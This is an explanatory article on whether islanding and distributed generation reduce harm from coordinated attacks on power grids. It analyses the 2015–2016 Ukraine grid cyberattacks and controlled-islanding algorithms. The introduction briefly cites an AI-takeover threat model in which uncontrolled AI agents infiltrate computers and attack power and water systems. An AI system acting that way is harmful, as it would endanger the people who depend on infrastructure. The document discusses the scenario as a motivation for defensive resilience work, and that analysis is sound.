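# Grid islanding and distributed generation as protection against coordinated attacks on power systems

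## How a power grid works and what it means to fragment it

A power grid is the network of power stations, lines and switching sites that carries electricity from producers to users. An island is a part of the grid that runs on its own generation, electrically separate from the rest. Distributed generation means many small generators near the users, such as gas engines, solar panels and wind turbines, often with batteries. Engineers have long used both to get through storms and equipment failures. Russia's strikes on Ukraine's power system since 2022 have drawn attention to their use against deliberate attacks. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy security, now recommends distributed generation as a "strategic security asset" in its early-2026 report *Energy System Resilience*. It is much less clear whether a grid that can break into self-supplying pieces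 loses less in a coordinated attack, or mostly takes longer to put back together.

Concern about hostile AI is one reason to consider fragmenting the grid. In his 2022 Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky argued that a large enough population of AI systems with roughly human skills could infiltrate computers worldwide until they could disable or control most other equipment. Grid equipment runs on such computers. At the US research organisation RAND, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) presented a version of this scenario to officials, former officials and analysts in four tabletop exercises, described in *Infinite Potential*. In the scenario, a cyberattack hits vehicles, robots, water and power systems, and a week later investigators trace it to AI agents that nobody controls. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible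 by then, and that resilient infrastructure, with backups in place beforehand, would be vital to survival. These were opinions from two-hour discussions, and nobody simulated a grid. Still, they explain the appeal of physical fragmentation, which, if it works, limits the damage even before defenders have found or removed the attacker.

### From power station to user

A power station's generators turn the motion of a turbine into alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second. Before the current leaves the site, a transformer raises its voltage. Raising the voltage tenfold cuts the current needed to carry the same power to a tenth. Because the heat lost in a wire grows with the square of the current, the loss falls to a hundredth. High-voltage transmission lines then carry the power, sometimes for more than 400 miles, according to Lehigh University's *Transporting Electricity*.

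The lines end at substations, where transformers lower the voltage and switches direct the power onward. Distribution lines carry it the last few miles, and a final transformer near the customer reduces it to the voltage of a household socket. According to EIA's *Electricity in the US*, a guide from the federal energy statistics agency, this system links thousands of power plants to hundreds of millions of customers in the United States. Most local grids also connect to neighbouring grids for reliability and trade. A line that carries power between two grids or countries is called an interconnector.

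Substations are more important targets than their size suggests. They house protective relays, which automatically disconnect equipment before a fault damages it, and part of the control system, the computers and communication links that operators use to monitor and switch grid equipment. They are also choke points, so an attack on them can leave an undamaged power station with no way to deliver its output. The IEA reports that Russia used Soviet-era knowledge of Ukraine's grid to select substations that connect key generators, because repairs there are slow and expensive.

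### Why supply must match demand every second

A grid's wires store almost no energy. Norway's energy regulator, NVE (2025), calls electricity an "extremely perishable commodity" because power stations have to produce it in the same second that customers use it. When customers draw more power than the stations supply, the missing energy comes from the generators' rotation, and they slow down. The frequency of the current, which is 50 or 60 hertz (cycles per second) depending on the country, follows the generators' speed, so it falls in a shortage and rises in a surplus.

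Britain's system operator must routinely keep frequency within 0.5 hertz of 50 hertz and aims to keep it within 0.2, according to NESO's *What is frequency?*. The momentum of heavy spinning machines, which engineers call inertia, slows any change in frequency. Inside Energy, a US public-media project, compares these machines to shock absorbers. Solar panels and batteries have no spinning mass. NESO notes that frequency in Britain changes faster after an imbalance as large thermal stations are replaced by cleaner and more decentralised sources. In 2020 it launched a service that responds to frequency changes within half a second.

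If frequency falls too far, protective relays disconnect generators to prevent damage. That deepens the shortfall, which pushes the frequency down further, and the whole grid can lose power within seconds or minutes. The main defence is load shedding, which means deliberately disconnecting some customers to balance supply and demand for the others.

Restarting a dead grid is hard because most power stations need electricity for their own pumps, fans and controls before they can produce any. A black start is a restart from generators that need no outside power. Solar panels and batteries connect to the grid through inverters, power electronics that turn direct current into alternating current. Most inverters also need a running grid because they follow its voltage and frequency, and they stop when it goes down. A grid-forming inverter can set voltage and frequency by itself.

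An island has to meet all these conditions with fewer machines and a smaller margin for error. Opening the switches around a town creates an island only if something inside can keep supply and demand balanced; otherwise it causes a blackout. According to the IEA, Ukraine's Soviet-era grid had ample spare generation and a strong transmission network but was not designed to run as islands for long periods.

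### Three things "fragmentation" can mean

Talk of a fragmented or decentralised grid can refer to electrical separation, to dispersed generation, or to independent control. They protect against different things.

Electrical separation is the ability of parts of a grid to run as islands. Controlled islanding means deliberately splitting a grid along chosen lines so that the parts survive a disturbance. A microgrid is a local network with its own sources and controls that can run connected to the main grid or alone. Separation limits how far an electrical disturbance spreads, since a falling frequency cannot cross an open switch.

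How dispersed generation is depends on how many sites produce the power and how close they are to users. The IEA calls a system centralised if it relies on a few large supply points and decentralised if supply comes from many. It reserves "distributed" for systems that also have backup sources at the points of demand. Ukraine's new plants include many cogeneration units, which produce electricity and useful heat together. Dispersal limits how much supply an attacker can remove by destroying one site, but it protects less if the output of many sites has to pass through the same substation.

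Control is independent when no single command, account or design flaw can affect many units at once. Without that independence, many units can fail together because they share a weakness, which is called common-cause failure. Separate ownership is not enough to prevent this, because a thousand owners may have bought the same inverter with the same software and factory settings.

Actual grids mix these properties in most of the possible ways:

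- Most of Texas runs on a grid electrically separate from the two larger ones that cover the rest of the United States. It still draws much of its power from big central stations, and one operator balances the whole. That is separation with rather little of the other two.
- In continental Europe, more than twenty countries have their own grid operators with their own control rooms, but their grids run in step at a single frequency. When a large plant fails in one country, the frequency moves in all of them. Control is largely independent, and in normal running there is no separation.
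- In February 2022 an attack on a satellite communications company, an hour before Russia's invasion of Ukraine, cost a German energy company its remote monitoring of more than 5,800 wind turbines. The turbines were dispersed. Their communications were not independent.

Puerto Rico is harder to classify because it has dispersed generation and homes that can run separately from the grid, but many of their batteries share a dispatch network. By 2025, companies called aggregators had combined more than 81,000 home batteries there into a "virtual power plant", which delivers 20 to 30 megawatts in emergencies on automated instructions. Many homes with solar panels and batteries kept their lights on when the central system failed during Hurricane Fiona in 2022. Owners can set a reserve level or opt out of dispatch, which restores some independence, though the reserve level is presumably also a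 software setting.

Programmers have run into the same ambiguity. In a 2017 essay, republished as FEE's *What Does Decentralization Really Mean*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin proposed three largely independent axes for computer networks: how many machines there are, how many people or organisations ultimately control them, and whether both halves would keep working if someone cut the system in two. These axes fit power grids closely, but they leave out shared equipment, which may matter most for a grid under cyberattack.

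Evidence for one of these properties is easily mistaken for evidence of another. The IEA's statement that distributed assets are "inherently harder to target" is convincing for missile attacks, because the attacker has to locate and hit each site. The same report warns that every small unit, storage system and inverter is a potential digital entry point. Adding ten thousand identical units may provide very little protection against an attacker who comes through the computer network, and could make the grid more vulnerable.

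### Measuring an attack by depth and length

Asking whether fragmentation "works" gets nowhere without a measure of harm. The simplest one combines an outage's depth, meaning the share of demand that goes unmet, with its length. If $d(t)$ is the unmet share at time $t$, the harm of an outage lasting until time $T$ is

$$H = \int_0^T d(t)\,dt$$

which is the area under the outage curve. Where the depth stays constant, the area is just depth multiplied by length. A convenient unit is the load-hour: one hour of the whole system's demand. The International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, Electropedia, has a close relative called system-minutes, the energy a system failed to supply in an incident divided by its annual peak load.

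The underlying quantity is unserved energy, the electricity customers wanted during an outage but did not get. Official definitions can be narrower. The AEMC Reliability Panel's *Definition of unserved energy* (2019), written for Australia's national electricity market, counts only interruptions caused by too little generation or interconnector capacity. That definition is of little use for judging attacks because it would exclude outages caused by wrecked distribution lines.

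Utilities already measure storms in much this way, usually by counting customers instead of load. In *Resiliency metrics quantifying emergency response in a distribution system*, Pandey, Kandaperumal and colleagues (2025) multiply the number of customers in each outage by its duration and add up the results, which gives the area under the curve in customer-hours. Two of their nine storms show why duration matters. One interrupted service to 107,578 customers, for a total of about 370,000 customer-hours. Another affected 111,156 customers, only 3% more, but the total was about 576,000 customer-hours, or 56% more, because crews took longer to restore service.

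Fragmentation blunts an attack if it reduces the depth of the outage, and it slows recovery if it increases the length. It may well do both, in which case the harm depends on depth multiplied by length. Suppose an attack blacks out an entire grid, and operators restore everything after 6 hours. The harm is 1 × 6 = 6 load-hours. Now suppose a fragmented grid keeps 60% of its load through the same attack, but the other 40% stays dark for 10 days. The harm is 0.4 × 240 = 96 load-hours, sixteen times as much. In a more realistic recovery, the missing 40% comes back steadily over the 10 days, which halves the harm to 48 load-hours, still eight times that of the total blackout.

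The fragmented grid can also do worse. With a shortfall of 40%, it does better only if it recovers within 15 hours (0.4 × 15 = 6), or if the unfragmented grid would have stayed dark for more than four days. The result therefore depends heavily on how long a unified grid would take to recover from the same attack, and that depends on whether the attacker has only opened switches or has destroyed equipment. Ukraine had a shortfall of about this size in mid-January 2026, when it had roughly 11 gigawatts of capacity against 18 gigawatts of demand, which left 39% unmet.

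Past averages are a poor guide to how large such an event might be. Ahmad and Dobson (2026), in *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI*, studied outage records from five US utilities and found that the largest events varied over several orders of magnitude. The chance of exceeding a given size fell roughly as a power of that size, and at three of the utilities the exponent was below 1. At the lowest exponent, 0.71, an event ten times as large is only about five times as rare. A distribution with an exponent below 1 has no finite average, so the historical mean keeps jumping as new extremes occur. Ahmad and Dobson avoid this problem by adding up logarithms, which suits a utility tracking its performance over several years. For comparing two outcomes of one attack, the plain area is easier to interpret.

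### Which loads go dark

Load-hours count every kilowatt-hour equally, although some uses of electricity matter far more than others. Critical load is the demand that must be served first, such as hospitals, water pumps and heating plants. According to the IEA, a hospital in the Ukrainian city of Zhytomyr uses solar power and 30-kilowatt-hour batteries to keep intensive care and surgery running for several hours in a blackout. At Ukraine's January demand, one such battery holds about 1/600,000 of a load-hour. A fragmented grid could therefore score badly on load-hours and still save many lives, provided the islands form around critical loads.

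The distribution of the cuts matters too. With a 40% shortfall, operators can leave the same 40% of customers without power throughout, or rotate the cuts so that everyone has power for part of the day. Rotation needs working lines and switches between the places that have power and the places that lack it, and a fragmented grid may not have these. Ukraine's rolling cuts during its 39% shortfall were uneven, and some areas, including Kyiv, were without power for 17 hours a day or more.

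One could weight each lost kilowatt-hour by its worth to the customer, which economists call the value of lost load. The IEA describes a way to price protective measures with this value, multiplying the losses a measure avoids by the probability of the event. We can estimate that probability from records for storms, but the estimate is mostly judgement for a coordinated attack by a state and guesswork for one by an AI.

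The tenth day of an outage probably does more harm than the first, because backup generators run out of diesel, water tanks empty and buildings cool down. Shortages just after the 2022 invasion threatened the diesel supply for generators at Ukrainian hospitals, water utilities and telecommunications networks. If later hours do more harm than early ones, the 96 load-hours in the example understate the damage, and a grid that stays partly dark for ten days looks even worse compared with one that goes fully dark for an afternoon.

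## The 2015 and 2016 cyberattacks on Ukraine's grid

On 23 December 2015, and again on 17 December 2016, attackers blacked out parts of Ukraine by opening switches through the grid's own control systems. These were the only confirmed blackouts caused by hackers as of April 2022, according to *Sandworm Hackers Attempted A Third Blackout In Ukraine*, a news article reposted by Packet Storm. The article attributes both attacks to Sandworm, a hacking unit of Russia's military intelligence service. The power stations and lines were undamaged, so the companies could restore supply by closing the switches again if someone could reach them.

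### 23 December 2015

The most detailed public reconstruction is *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing security information, produced it with the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. The attackers got into the companies' office computers more than six months before the outage. They stole passwords, moved from the office networks into the control systems and learned how the operators worked the equipment.

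The 2015 attackers struck three regional distribution companies, one serving the area around Kyiv and the others serving Prykarpattia and Chernivtsi in western Ukraine. *Ukraine Cyber-Induced Power Outage* (Whitehead, Owens and colleagues, 2017) puts the first unauthorised switching at 3:30 p.m. The second company was attacked a minute later and the third at about 4:00. The attackers opened circuit breakers, the heavy switches that connect and disconnect lines, at more than 50 substations. About 225,000 customers lost power, a load of just over 130 megawatts.

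Operators could see the cursors moving on their screens but could not take back control. At 4:10 p.m. staff at one company disabled the administrator account the attackers were using, but the attackers carried on with a second one. The staff then shut down the whole control system, and finally the remote connection. One company cut off remote access early enough to save a single substation. The attack lasted about an hour.

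According to E-ISAC, the attackers caused the outage by using the companies' own control software as an operator would, and malware only helped them get in and delay the repairs. Press coverage at the time had blamed malware found on the companies' computers for the outage itself.

To cause that delay, the attackers wiped computers, changed passwords and permanently disabled some of the devices that carry commands to substations. They also set backup power supplies to switch off. At one company this shut down the internal telephone system and cut contact with regional offices and substations, according to ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), a restricted alert from the US government's response team for industrial control systems.

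Automated calls also swamped the companies' telephone lines. E-ISAC thought the main purpose was probably to frustrate customers, but Whitehead and colleagues report that the Kyiv company publicly said the calls had slowed its response. Its control screens were dead, so it needed customers to tell it where the power was out.

The evidence for this account is good by the standards of cyberattacks. The US government team interviewed staff at six Ukrainian organisations. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, the public version of the team's alert, acknowledges that the team could not examine the technical evidence independently. Analysts at SANS did see forensic data and gave the claim of a cyberattack their highest credibility rating.

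### Restoring supply by hand

The companies ended the outage by manual operation, sending technicians to the substations to close the breakers. The Kyiv company reported outages of about three hours. Idaho National Laboratory's *Baltavia Substation Power Outage* (2020) gives a total restoration time of under four hours, while most other accounts give up to six.

The harm was small even on the longest estimate of the outage. If all 130 megawatts had stayed off for six hours, the unserved energy would have been 780 megawatt-hours. That is less than three minutes of national demand at the 18 gigawatts Ukraine needed in January 2026. E-ISAC also rated the effect on the national power system as low, though it expected the three companies to view the effect differently.

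The speed of the recovery owed little to planning. According to ICS-CERT, none of the companies had prepared for an intruder running their control system, but their staff had experience operating the network by hand. *Ten Years After Ukraine’s Power Grid Cyberattack*, by Robert Lee and Tim Conway, who also co-wrote the E-ISAC analysis, argues that people often mistake the six-hour restoration for a defensive success. The crews did what they already knew to do when lightning or a breakdown knocked out equipment.

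Normal remote control took far longer to return. Two months after the attack, all three companies were still running under what US investigators called "constrained operations". The manufacturer could not repair the disabled communication devices, so the companies had to replace them. Lee and Conway say the companies lost automation for almost a year. *CRASHOVERRIDE*, an earlier analysis by Lee's security firm Dragos, says the loss lasted a year or more in some places.

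None of this appears in the load-hours, because customers had power throughout, but it left the grid weaker. Without remote control, someone has to travel to a substation to do switching that an operator would normally do from a desk. A storm or a second attack during those months would presumably have caused longer outages. A measure that counts only unserved energy will therefore understate the damage from an attack on control systems, at least until the next emergency.

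### 17 December 2016

A year later the attackers hit one site, the North substation just outside Kyiv. It is part of the transmission grid, whereas the 2015 attacks hit distribution networks, and much of the capital's supply passes through it. Equipment there went offline at 11:53 p.m., and power was back by 1:05 a.m., according to C4ISRNET's *How a power grid got hacked* (2017).

IBTimes UK's *Ukraine investigates possible cyberattack on power grid in Kiev* reported similar times from the head of Ukrenergo, the national transmission operator, who said engineers switched to manual operation, began restoring power within 30 minutes and finished in about 75 minutes. The lost load was 200 megawatts, about a fifth of what Kyiv uses at night. UC Santa Cruz's *Ukraine blackouts caused by malware attacks warn against evolving cybersecurity threats* (2024) describes this as a fifth of Kyiv's citizens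 losing power, but Idaho National Laboratory says that fewer customers lost power than in 2015.

The 2016 attack cut off more power than the 2015 attack, but for much less time. It left at most 250 megawatt-hours of demand unserved (200 megawatts × 1.25 hours), about a third of the upper estimate for 2015.

The 2016 attack mattered more for its method than its size, because it used software to open the breakers, which people had done by hand in 2015, one screen at a time. Lee and Conway say that work that had taken 20 people 45 minutes now took 45 seconds. The software, which analysts call CRASHOVERRIDE or Industroyer, could issue commands in several of the communication protocols that grid equipment uses, so its makers could adapt it to other sites without starting again.

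Automation made the switching sixty times faster, but it sped up the preparation much less. Joe Slowik, an analyst at Dragos, studied recovered logs and code for *Anatomy of an Attack* (2018). He found that the attackers were inside the operator's office network by October 2016 at the latest, and may have started trying to get in that January. They reached the control network at the beginning of December. They therefore needed at least two months, and perhaps most of a year, to get into position at a single organisation. Slowik called the direct effects "rather unimpressive" given what the software could do.

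Dragos expected that an attack using the software at many sites at once would cause outages lasting hours, or possibly a few days, but not weeks. In one of its scenarios, the software triggers the grid's automatic protection, which cuts off a substation. Dragos calls this "islanding", though it usually would not be islanding in the sense used here, because the substation would have no generation of its own. The scenario shows that an attacker can use automatic separation, a safety feature, to cause outages.

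### Was the 2016 attack meant to destroy equipment?

The 2016 software included a tool for disabling protective relays, but the tool failed because of errors in its code. In its first analysis, in June 2017, Dragos thought that such a tool could spread an outage to more substations and lines. Slowik later re-examined the attack and concluded that the blackout was only a first step towards physical destruction, which Dragos describes as the attackers' "most-likely intention".

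On this reading, the attackers expected Ukrenergo to restore supply by hand, as the distribution companies had in 2015. The attackers would open the breakers, wipe the computers so that the engineers could no longer see the state of the substation, and then disable the relays. Engineers hurrying to close the breakers would send current through transmission equipment that no longer had its normal protection, and a surge could wreck it. SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage* quotes Dragos's estimate that the outage might then have lasted "months or longer".

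It is fairly clear that the attackers wanted to disable the relays, because the tool had no other use and was written for the make of relay installed at the substation.

It is less certain that the attackers wanted to destroy equipment. The order of the steps fits that aim, which would explain why they attacked the relays after the power was already off. But disabling relays can also spread an outage, which was Dragos's own first explanation. Marina Krotofil, a researcher who presented early findings on the attack in January 2017, told Archer News that the attackers could have done more damage but did not seem to have intended to. She said this five months before Dragos and the antivirus firm ESET published their analyses of the software, so her remark is only weak evidence against the hypothesis. Slowik's explanation seems more likely than not, but it infers the attackers' purpose from code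 and timing, and nobody has produced orders or a confession to confirm it.

The idea that the plan would have worked has the least support. Dragos itself says this "remains unclear", because transmission systems have many other safeguards. The attackers also reached fewer of the operator's control systems than they had aimed for. Slowik found that the software was set to start wiping computers two hours after it began its attack, by which time the engineers had restored supply. The engineers may have been quicker than the attackers expected.

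The possibility that closing a breaker could complete the attack makes manual operation a riskier fallback. Crews should first check that the relays still work at every affected substation, which could add hours to a restoration that took little more than one hour in 2016. Any island that had to re-energise its own lines would need the same check.

### Two more attempts in 2022

In April 2022, weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's computer emergency response team and ESET reported a new version of the 2016 software, Industroyer2, which targeted high-voltage substations. The attack failed, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

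The attackers had more success that October. According to SecurityWeek, the security firm Mandiant investigated the incident and concluded that they had probably caused an outage by tripping a substation's breakers during mass missile strikes on Ukrainian infrastructure. Two days later they wiped computers at the same organisation, which Mandiant thought might have been partly to remove evidence.

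Missiles hit the grid on the same day, so it is hard to say how much the breakers added to the harm. The combination is worrying mainly because it could slow recovery. Crews who have to drive to a substation and work its switches need passable roads and a substation that is still standing, and they may already be busy repairing bomb damage elsewhere.

### Three companies, one attack

The three distribution companies attacked in 2015 had their own control rooms and networks, and each used a different make of software to manage its distribution network. This organisational separation did not prevent a simultaneous attack. The attackers learned all three software systems and struck all three companies within half an hour.

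Part of the explanation is that the companies shared weaknesses despite being organised separately. They all ran ordinary office computers that the attackers could wipe in the same way, and they allowed remote access to their control systems with only a username and password. E-ISAC notes that the attackers' plan had to work across different control software, and that they looked for weaknesses common to all of it.

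Still, the separation made the attack more work, because the attackers had to study each company's system and needed a large team to work the controls at the same time. Ukraine's other distribution companies kept supplying their customers. The attackers also broke into three other organisations, some of them outside the power sector, without disrupting their operations. They may have run out of people or wanted only a demonstration. E-ISAC regards the choice of targets as an open question, so the limited extent of the outages should not be attributed to fragmentation alone.

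Separate organisations can also differ in how well they defend themselves. Only one of the six organisations in the US investigation monitored its control network as ICS-CERT recommends, and it was not among the three that lost supply. One case proves very little, but independence ought to bring this kind of benefit, since a single company with one security policy would have been either protected or exposed everywhere.

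The protection a grid gets from having many owners is probably shrinking. Lee and Conway argue that infrastructure was defensible for decades because every site was different and attackers had to tailor their work to each one. Operators have since standardised their equipment. Lee and Conway point to PIPEDREAM, a later set of attack tools that can work in almost any industrial environment, which defenders found before anybody used it. If attackers can reuse one tool at many companies, splitting a grid among more owners will protect it less than it did in 2015.

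A company can also divide control internally. E-ISAC suggests limiting each operator's workstation to part of the network, so that an intruder who takes over the workstation for the eastern breakers cannot use it to open the western ones. It adds that an attacker may then bypass the workstation and send commands directly to the equipment. The company would therefore also need to check where commands originate.

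Islands and local generation played no part in either recovery, though they could have helped some customers during the outages. In 2015 a town with its own generators could in principle have kept its power on while the breakers were open, if its supply matched its demand and the attackers had not reached its controls too. This would have spared the town a few hours of outage at most. Those hours would have mattered a lot to a hospital, and batteries like those at the Zhytomyr hospital would have covered most or all of them. For the grid as a whole, getting a technician to the substation was the better remedy, because the main grid was healthy and could supply customers again once the breakers were closed.

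E-ISAC recommended that companies learn to run the larger system with "operational islands" when they cannot quickly recover particular assets. The phrase appears in a passage about replacing damaged computer and communication equipment. It may mean parts of a network that operators can manage separately, whether or not those parts generate their own power, so the recommendation is weak support for electrical islanding.

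### Would manual operation work on a more automated grid?

Ukraine's crews had switches they could operate on site, recent practice, and enough people near the affected substations. Utilities that have relied on automation for years may have lost some of these advantages. ICS-CERT raised this concern in March 2016, warning that US infrastructure generally depends more on automation than Ukraine's and needs a comprehensive plan for running or shutting down safely when attackers turn its own control system against it. This was the untested judgement of investigators who had just returned from Ukraine.

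The effect of staffing is easy to estimate roughly. If an attack opens breakers at $N$ substations, $C$ crews are available and each visit takes $t$ hours including travel, the last substation comes back after

$$T = \left\lceil \frac{N}{C} \right\rceil t$$

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number of rounds. Take 50 substations, as in 2015, and three hours per visit. With 25 crews the work takes two rounds, or six hours. With five crews it takes ten rounds, or 30 hours.

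The three-hour figure comes from an Idaho National Laboratory training exercise about a fictional country, Baltavia, whose utility has cut costs until it has only enough line workers to handle a limited number of substations at once. Because the exercise is fictional and the crew numbers here are assumptions, the result is only an illustration. If every substation carries an equal share of the 130 megawatts, unserved energy rises from 585 megawatt-hours with 25 crews to 2,145 with five. Sending crews to the most important substations first would reduce the harm but not shorten the total time.

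The formula also leaves out the staff needed after the initial emergency. A utility that loses remote control for most of a year needs people for routine switching and for each new fault. A small workforce might manage 30 hours of emergency work but struggle over the following ten months. Retired staff and neighbouring utilities can help for a while, though neighbours may be less willing to lend crews if they think they will be attacked next.

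Highly automated grids do have some advantages. A well-connected transmission network can often lose a substation without any customer noticing, because the power takes another route, and Dragos notes that de-energising a line or substation sometimes has no immediate effect. North American operators also rehearse for storms and cyberattacks in a regular exercise called GridEx. A utility that keeps clean offline copies of its control software could rebuild the system and switch substations back on remotely, but only if the communication devices at the substations survive or the utility has spares. In 2015 the attackers destroyed some of these devices to prevent remote restoration.

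A highly automated grid could therefore recover from a 2015-style attack, but probably not in six hours unless the utility had kept or rebuilt the ability to operate it by hand. This takes fairly ordinary preparation: enough trained people within driving distance, switches that work without the network, radios that do not depend on the office telephone system, and spare devices in a warehouse. Utilities have to pay for all this even in years without an attack, when cutting field crews can look like a sensible saving.

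## How a grid is split into islands on purpose

Ukraine's crews could spend hours reclosing breakers in 2015 and 2016 because the rest of the grid was healthy. When a disturbance threatens the whole grid, there may only be seconds to act, and controlled islanding is meant for those cases. Han, Xu and Hill (2026), in *Power Grid Topology Control*, describe it as a last resort for confining the disturbance to a single island. The sequence is roughly this:

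1. Detect that the grid is becoming unstable and will not recover by itself.
2. Choose which lines to open.
3. Open them at nearly the same moment.
4. Shed load in any island that has too little generation, or reduce output where there is too much.
5. Hold each island's frequency and voltage steady with the machines it has left.

Step 4 sometimes has to come before step 3, because an island that starts with a large shortage can collapse before any relay has time to shed load.

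### Detecting the point of no return

Generators on a healthy grid turn in step, with each rotor at a slightly different angle. A short circuit near a power station prevents it from delivering power while the turbine keeps pushing, so the rotor speeds up and moves ahead of the others. If relays clear the fault quickly, the electrical forces between the generators pull the rotor back, but once the angle has grown too large, those forces can no longer keep the generators synchronized. Voltages then swing widely, and relays start disconnecting lines and generators with no overall plan.

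An islanding scheme has to act at what Han and colleagues call the "point of no return", beyond which nothing else can prevent a collapse. If it acts earlier, it blacks out customers whose power ordinary controls might have kept on.

Many detection methods use sensors that record voltages across the grid on a common clock. Some then calculate a Lyapunov exponent, a measure of how fast two nearly identical paths of a system move apart. A positive value is a sign of instability. The survey *Lyapunov Exponents in Power Systems* (2026) describes a scheme by Rashidi and Farjah that calculates these exponents from voltages just after a fault. A trained classifier then uses them to predict whether the grid will become unstable. The scheme also compares generators in pairs to find which are moving together, then looks for the boundary that leaves the smallest gap between generation and load.

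In 2020, Ayer and Gokaraju proposed a much simpler method that uses relays at the generators to detect when a machine is falling out of step. According to Han and colleagues, this removes the need for wide-area communication and complex calculation.

Several earlier timing methods relied on groups of generators engineers had worked out in advance. Han and colleagues warn that these groups may not fit the disturbance that occurs. This is a particular worry in a coordinated attack, which could disable several stations and lines in a combination nobody had studied.

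### Choosing where to cut

Generators that swing together should stay together, because an island whose machines are pulling apart will fail even if it has enough power. The usual way to find these groups, called slow coherency, starts from a simplified equation for small movements of the rotors:

$$\ddot{\Delta\delta} = M^{-1}K\,\Delta\delta$$

Here $\Delta\delta$ lists how far each rotor's angle is from its normal value, the two dots denote acceleration, $M$ contains the generators' inertias, and $K$ describes the electrical coupling between them. The equation's solutions are patterns of oscillation. In the slowest ones, whole regions swing against each other, and generators that swing together belong in the same group.

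The next task is to draw boundaries around the groups. In the basic model that Han and colleagues present, the best boundary is the one that sheds the least load:

$$\min \sum_i \left(d_i^* - d_i\right)$$

where $d_i^*$ is the demand at location $i$ before the split and $d_i$ is the demand the island can still serve there. Power must balance at every location, no line may exceed its limit, each island must be in one connected piece, and each generator must stay with its group.

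Other researchers minimise the power flow that the split interrupts. In *Q-MAP* (2026), for example, the cost of opening the line between locations $i$ and $j$ is

$$w_{ij} = \frac{|P_{ij}| + |P_{ji}|}{2}$$

where $P_{ij}$ and $P_{ji}$ are the flows measured from its two ends in megawatts. The two aims overlap. If we ignore losses, an island's shortage or surplus equals the net flow across its boundary, which cannot be larger than the sum of the flows on the opened lines. Cutting through lightly loaded lines therefore guarantees a small imbalance. The reverse is not true. An island that imports 200 megawatts on one line and exports 200 on another is perfectly balanced, but opening both lines interrupts 400 megawatts, and the power may overload other lines as it finds a new path inside the island.

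Han and colleagues simulate a short circuit on a standard test network with 39 nodes and ten generators. The fault lasts from 0.1 to 0.5 seconds, after which the generators lose synchronism. The coherency method sorts them into three groups, and the optimisation finds five lines whose opening creates three islands. When the simulated switches open at 1 second, the generators within each island regain synchronism. On a real grid, detection, calculation and switching would all have to fit into the half-second after the fault ended.

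Choosing where to cut a grid is hard because the number of possible cuts grows quickly with the size of the network. The 39-node network has 46 lines and transformers, each of which can be open or closed, which gives $2^{46}$, or about 70 trillion, combinations. Most are useless, and a program needs a way to avoid checking them.

One fast approach is spectral clustering, which represents the grid as a network of stronger and weaker connections and uses the eigenvectors of a matrix to find where it splits most easily. Davarikia (2020), in *Constraint Clustering Based Islanding Scheme For Power Networks*, used it to minimise the interrupted power flow while keeping coherent generators together. Generator grouping was the only constraint, so an island could satisfy it and still have poor voltages. *Multi-Layer Spectral Clustering Approach to Intentional Islanding In Bulk Power Systems* (2019)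 notes that adding voltage constraints generally makes the optimisation problem much harder.

Mixed-integer programming, which combines on-off decisions with continuous quantities such as power flows, can handle many more constraints but can become slow on large networks. Researchers have therefore looked for objectives with diminishing returns, a property called submodularity, because a simple step-by-step search can then come within a provable distance of the best answer. *Controlled Islanding via Weak Submodularity* (2018) combined generator grouping and power imbalance in one objective with a looser form of this property, and tested it on networks of 39 and 118 nodes.

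*Controlled Islanding and Reconnection with Stability Guarantees via Submodular Optimization* (Cheng and Clark, 2026) builds stability into the choice of islands, whereas many optimisation methods choose a split first and then simulate it to check whether it is stable. The method also plans which stable islands to rejoin afterwards. Its stability conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so it may reject some splits that would have worked. The numerical tests used linear model systems, which are much simpler than a collapsing power grid.

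Four papers from 2026, *REGRID-QAOA*, *PACE-QAOA*, *SPLIT-Q* and *Q-MAP*, adapt the problem to quantum computers. All four minimise the cost of the opened lines while keeping coherent generators together. The number of generator groups fixes the number of islands in *PACE-QAOA*, and *SPLIT-Q* adds a minimum number of generator and load locations per island. Faster solvers would be useful, but they would probably not help with the main difficulty in an attack, which is that the measurements may be false and some of the chosen switches may not work.

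A less drastic alternative is to leave some lines between the parts connected. Bialek and Vahidinasab proposed this "tree partitioning" in 2022 as a first step that limits load shedding, with full islanding to follow only if stability is still at risk. Han and colleagues say the method has not yet been comprehensively validated in simulations of the grid's behaviour over time.

### How fast an unbalanced island fails

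Immediately after a split, an island's frequency changes at the rate

$$\frac{df}{dt} = \frac{f_0\,\Delta P}{2HS}$$

where:

- $f$ is the frequency in hertz and $t$ is time in seconds, so $df/dt$ is in hertz per second;
- $f_0$ is the normal frequency;
- $\Delta P$ is generation minus demand in megawatts, which is negative in a shortage;
- $H$ is the inertia constant in seconds, meaning the energy stored in the spinning machines at normal speed divided by their rating;
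- $S$ is the machines' combined rating in megavolt-amperes (MVA), a unit close to megawatts of capacity.

Consider an invented city with 275 megawatts of demand and 40 megawatts of local generation, which imports the rest. Its generators have $S = 50$ MVA and $H = 3$ seconds, and $f_0$ is 50 hertz. If the city is suddenly on its own with all its customers still connected, the shortage is 235 megawatts, and

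$$\frac{df}{dt} = \frac{50 \times (40 - 275)}{2 \times 3 \times 50} \approx -39 \text{ hertz per second}$$

Suppose the generators' relays disconnect them at 47.5 hertz. The frequency reaches that level in about 0.06 seconds, roughly the time a high-voltage circuit breaker takes to open. The formula is exact only for the first instant, since demand falls somewhat as frequency and voltage drop, but no scheme triggered by falling frequency could act in time to keep this city's power on.

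Now suppose that the city first cuts its demand to 45 megawatts of critical load and separates afterwards. The shortage is 5 megawatts, and

$$\frac{df}{dt} = \frac{50 \times (40 - 45)}{2 \times 3 \times 50} \approx -0.8 \text{ hertz per second}$$

The frequency now takes three seconds to fall to 47.5 hertz, which is too short for a person to decide what to do but long enough for automatic relays to shed the last 5 megawatts. If the relays take half a second, the frequency stops falling at about 49.6 hertz. Bringing it back to 50 takes a small surplus of generation, so the relays should shed slightly more than 5 megawatts.

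Islanding keeps power on for only 40 of the city's 275 megawatts of load, which reduces the share of load lost from 100% to 85%. That is a poor result in load-hours, but islanding also keeps 89% of the critical load supplied.

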